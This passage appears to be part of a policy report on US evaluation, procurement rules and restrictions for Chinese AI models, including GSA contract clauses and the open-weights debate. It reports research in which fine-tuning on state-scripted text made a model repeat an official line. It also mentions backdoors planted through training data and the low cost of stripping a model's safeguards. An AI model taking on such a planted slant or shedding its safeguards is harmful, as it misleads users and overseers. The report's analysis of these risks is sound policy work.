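The evidence that Chinese models are becoming more aligned with the party is mixed. The July 2025 memo and SpeechMap's data both suggest tighter control in newer versions. But as of December 2025, the most censored model CAISI had tested was R1-0528, which is older than V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model", but CAISI has published no score since December 2025 that could support that claim about every model.

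Academic research reported by Fortune (2026) helps explain why Chinese-language answers are worse. Researchers gave a model additional training on text scripted by the Chinese state. The model had previously answered that China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 such examples it described China as democratic and used the party's term "people's democracy". A model can therefore learn the official line from its training text, even if no developer writes a rule about topics such as Tiananmen.

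The researchers then asked American models the same political questions in both languages. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was the more favorable one to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. That percentage doesn't measure how much more favorable the answers were, and American models scored only 2 to 3% on CAISI's test. Still, the result suggests that some of the slant in Chinese models comes from the Chinese-language internet, where state media are a large presence, and some from deliberate tuning, which CAISI's score can't distinguish.

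### Running the models elsewhere and retraining them

The findings hold when the models run outside China. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models' weights and ran them itself, so the party narratives came from the models, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Promptfoo also found the censorship in the open version. CAISI's method may understate what users of the Chinese companies' own apps see, because an app can add further filters.

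The evidence on retraining is mixed. The American company CTGT tested smaller models that it had distilled from Chinese ones by training them on the larger models' answers. It used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question related to China and a similar one that did not mention it. A model that dodges the first question but answers the second frankly is treating China as a special case. CTGT concluded that the censorship can be undone, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The company had an interest in that result because it was testing its own products.

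The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* is more pessimistic. In the agency's tests, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the party's guidance. China Media Project had similarly questioned whether the makers of the "uncensored" DeepSeek models that programmers were sharing online knew what to look for.

These results are compatible, because retraining probably removes refusals much more reliably than it removes slant. Refusals are easy to find and train away, since a developer can collect the questions that a model won't answer. People will notice a slant in how the model frames Xinjiang or the war in Ukraine only if they think to ask about the subject and know it well enough. An agency that buys a retrained Chinese model would need to test it again, in Chinese as well as English.

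### How people received the DeepSeek evaluation

Lutnick presented the evaluation as a victory, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Republican Congressman Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said it confirmed old warnings and compared the problem to "Huawei on steroids".

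In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026), a CNAS researcher supports more testing and opposes a ban on Chinese models. The researcher writes that CAISI's five reports on Chinese models found "deep ideological alignment" with the party, but only the two from 2025 include scores for such alignment.

Lutnick's claim depends heavily on which American models one picks. Of the four in the comparison, only gpt-oss is open-weight, so it is the closest alternative for someone who wants to run a model on their own servers. CAISI later published scores for V3.1 and gpt-oss on eight benchmarks. V3.1 did better on six, including a software engineering test (55% against 43%), and worse on the two hacking tests. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5 but was ahead of the main American model that people could download. Which American model one picks matters less for the party-narrative test, where they all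 scored low.

A more basic objection is that a government office should not decide which political claims are misleading. Some claims are easy to judge, such as a denial that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, but others are harder. A grader could mistake a model's accurate report of Beijing's view of the South China Sea for an endorsement. The best defense of CAISI's results is that SpeechMap and the Swedish agency, which have no stake in American policy, found a similar slant.

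### Is the policy consistent?

The White House wanted Chinese models tested for Communist Party ideology while it held American vendors to the US government's standard of objectivity. It is fair to ask why the Chinese government's influence on a chatbot is propaganda while the US government's is neutrality. The question is sharper because the White House wanted references to misinformation removed from NIST's risk guide, yet NIST's own testing center later counted "inaccurate and misleading" narratives in Chinese models.

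The usual reply is that China requires its AI companies to uphold "core socialist values" in the models they offer, while the American rule covers only federal purchases and allows a slant that the developer discloses. This difference is real and rebuts the claim that the two policies are equivalent, but it is a weaker response to the narrower complaint that the president's order singles out DEI.

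The two policies are most consistent on accuracy. CAISI defines party narratives as inaccurate or misleading, so a model that repeats one fails the order's truth-seeking principle, whatever its politics. That principle applies equally to American and Chinese models, and an agency could enforce it without deciding what counts as ideology. But CAISI's narrative test covers only Beijing's claims, not false claims that American officials or parties would like a model to repeat.

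## Do federal rules now favor American models and exclude Chinese ones?

Federal rules favor American models, and a contractor would now find it very hard to sell an agency a Chinese one through GSA. But the rules mostly cover what agencies buy, so they may still allow agency staff to download free Chinese models and contractors to use Chinese models in their own offices.

### From a preference to a ban and back

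In April 2025, three months before the Action Plan, OMB told agencies in memo M-25-22 to maximize their use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. Under this preference, an agency with good reasons could still buy a French or Japanese model.

GSA's March 2026 draft clause used the memo's phrase to define an American AI system. The phrase doesn't settle some cases, such as when a company downloads a Chinese model, retrains it in California and sells it under a new name. Some of the development happened in the United States, but most of what the model learned came from the original.

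GSA also turned the preference into a ban. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes a flat prohibition on foreign AI systems in GSA contract work, including any component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. The ban would have excluded models from close allies as well as from China and, read literally, an American product containing one open-source component from Canada.

In June GSA replaced the ban with two narrower rules, which Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) describes. Contractors had to "maximize" their use of LLMs that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate. Neither the LLM nor its core components could come from an entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government. GSA took its list of adversaries from Commerce Department regulations, which name China, Russia, Iran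 and North Korea among others. According to Jenner & Block, contractors could still include incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components or published research, if these brought no risk of foreign control. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' group, welcomed the change to risk-based screening (PSC, 2026).

The final clause keeps requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. It also adds an exception to flow-down, the duties that a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor need not pass on the origin and control requirements for fully open models or open-source components. The exception does not cover open-weight models.

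Suppose a contractor offers an agency a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. The contractor could build it on a closed American model, on a Chinese open-weight model that it downloads and runs in Virginia, or on Apertus, a fully open model that Swiss universities released in September 2025.

| Chatbot built on | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed American model | Allowed if its components are American too | Preferred | Allowed |
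| Chinese weights on a US server | Banned | Banned, because an adversary government can control the developer | Probably still excluded, with no exception for open weights |
| Fully open Swiss model | Banned | Possible, though contractors must favor American models | Easier, since subcontractors need not accept the origin terms |

Running the Chinese model on a server in Virginia doesn't help the contractor much. GSA's June test covered both who developed a model and who operated it, and using an American server changes only the operator. A contractor should assume that the developer still matters, because GSA kept foreign-control terms in the final clause and chose not to extend the exception to open weights.

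The Swiss model is not automatically acceptable either. The exception limits what the contractor must demand of its subcontractors, but the contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause.

### Why fully open models get an exception

The most likely reason for the different treatment is that outsiders can inspect a fully open model. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the architecture, the parameters, the training and data-processing code, and the datasets for training, validation and testing. A buyer could search the training text for Chinese state media or for planted examples that might create a backdoor. With enough money, the buyer could also retrain the model and compare the results. A buyer who has only the weights can test the model's behavior but can't inspect the data and code that produced it.

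Few agencies could check a dataset of trillions of words, and a developer might have used data it did not publish. The exception also does little to help the American open-weight models that the White House wants to promote. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss does not qualify as fully open because OpenAI kept its training data private. It can still satisfy the origin rule because its developer is American.

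GSA's June draft would have been much worse for such models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that contractors would have had to pass its requirements down to developers who might have no part in the government contract. A contractor who downloads gpt-oss can run it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI never sees the agency's data. Under the draft, the contractor would still have needed OpenAI to accept federal terms on protecting that data.

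Nvidia told GSA that publishers of open models could not meet these duties and would therefore be shut out of government contracting. The Professional Services Council also called the flow-down unworkable for open-weight developers. Palantir did not want to be responsible for models it had not built, and it argued that GSA has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule. Will reported that Microsoft shared the concern about third-party and open models.

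The objectors were right about this part of the draft, which would have undermined one White House policy while carrying out another, without protecting any data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Will reported that GSA largely adopted that principle in the final clause by passing requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

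### Bans on DeepSeek and the gaps that remain

In early 2025, well before GSA acted against Chinese AI, the Navy, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department told their staff not to use DeepSeek. These bans were mainly meant to prevent data leaks through DeepSeek's app, and they do not necessarily cover other companies' products that use its model weights.

Congress went further for the military. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems and restricts contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The law allows waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

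Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. It would require all federal agencies to stop buying and using AI that a federal council lists as coming from adversary countries, with some exceptions. In November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees were still recommending a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work, which suggests that no such government-wide law was in force. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

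Without such a law, three gaps remain:

- An agency that downloads Chinese weights for free buys nothing, so the purchasing rules do not apply.
- GSA's clause does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. A programmer could write payroll software for an agency with a coding assistant built on a Chinese model.
- Contracts signed before the clause took effect may lack its terms. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, leaves it to contracting officers whether to add new terms to contracts they have already awarded.

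In July 2026 GSA announced a separate supply-chain clause that it can use in some of these cases. The clause covers many kinds of products and includes foreign ownership and control among its risks. It allows GSA to remove a product from a contract, decline to extend the contract or terminate it, according to *GSA Introduces New Provision and Clause on Supply Chain Risk Monitoring* (2026).

American models are not guaranteed a place in federal procurement. The Pentagon had demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It then removed the company's models from its supply chain, and the D.C. Circuit later backed that decision, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

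### Has promoting American open models worked?

American developers have released more open models since July 2025, but it is hard to credit the Action Plan for the increase. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the plan came out, but it had announced in March that it was working on an open model. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2, a Seattle nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. This is a better example of federal support, though about half came from Nvidia. The startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion from private investors that October to build open American models.

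These efforts had not produced a leading American alternative by late 2026. In a report of 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that no American open-weight model offers the mix of price and performance that customers want. They also cited NIST's finding that the most capable open-weight model for hacking came from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. The policy has so far not achieved the White House's stated hope that American open models would become world standards.

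Price is part of the reason. The chairmen wrote that Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because state funds invest in them and the state subsidizes their computing. They also accused major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If the chairmen are right, American companies that publish open models are competing with rivals who don't bear the full cost of development. Federal purchasing rules can do little about this because most customers are private.

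The supply of open Chinese models may also shrink. In November 2026 Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026). If other Chinese companies do the same, American developers could gain users without improving their models.

### The House chairmen's case for a wider bar

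The two House committees had spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. The chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the economy because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American systems. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, tracking where they run, and building up American open models.

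The evidence that companies have adopted Chinese models is fairly strong, because it includes the companies' own records and internal evaluations. It is much weaker evidence about government use, since the three named companies deliver food, rent out homes and sell coding software. The chairmen also stressed that much of the use is hard to track, and nobody seems to know how many federal contractors rely on Chinese models.

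The chairmen compared the situation to that of the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. The chairmen argued that AI models will be even harder to deal with, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

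The comparison with Huawei is most convincing on how hard Chinese models are to trace. An inspector can recognize a Huawei radio on a tower but can't tell from a customer-service chatbot whose model weights it runs on. The chairmen are also right that companies adopt cheap technology long before officials agree on what to do about it.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on removal. A carrier replacing a Huawei radio must buy new hardware and send someone up the tower. Much of the equipment can stay when a company replaces an AI model, but the company has to redo its customization and test the new model, which the chairmen estimated can take months. Each product is therefore likely to cost less to replace, although there may be far more of them.

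It is also weaker on the power a supplier has over its customers. A carrier depends on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, but a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops cooperating. The developer can't take it back, as NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, noted in its 2024 report on open weights. Beijing could withhold the next model, and the chairmen cited reports that it has considered restricting access from abroad. Some newer licenses also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company could lose upgrades and fall behind its competitors, but its existing service would keep working.

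Some of the chairmen's most alarming examples do not support a purchasing ban, because criminals can download the models involved whether or not federal contractors may use them. The chairmen described breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also wrote that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The better argument for the ban is that a contractor's model may have hidden behavior or a slant that ordinary tests miss, and that GSA's clause leaves a gap for contractors' internal use.

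### The argument over open weights

In July 2026 more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models. They argued that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They added that open models keep customers from depending on one provider. Many signers sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from cheap models, but an agency that fears rising prices for closed models also has an interest in cheap ones.

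Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights. A bar on Chinese models in all federally funded work could stop some research of this kind, including tests for censorship. CAISI needed DeepSeek's weights to run its evaluation. Any bar should therefore exempt research and testing, as waivers under the defense act can.

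People worried about misuse point out that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. NTIA noted that the developer can no longer see or moderate what users do, and that open-weight models have far fewer effective safeguards overall. The House chairmen said that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars.

That objection applies to American open models as much as to Chinese ones. If an American company released weights as capable as Zhipu's, as the chairmen would presumably like, that would reduce the risk of Chinese influence, but criminals could still use the model for hacking. The administration has so far accepted the hacking risk. According to a New York Times report that Will cited, White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though they might change this as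 the technology advances.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the Republican chairmen who wrote the November report will lose their posts. Their successors may still support much of it, because the No Adversarial AI Act had sponsors from both parties and Khanna, a Democrat, has pressed CAISI to resume publishing its propaganda tests. They would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill and get Trump to sign it, or override his veto with two-thirds majorities.
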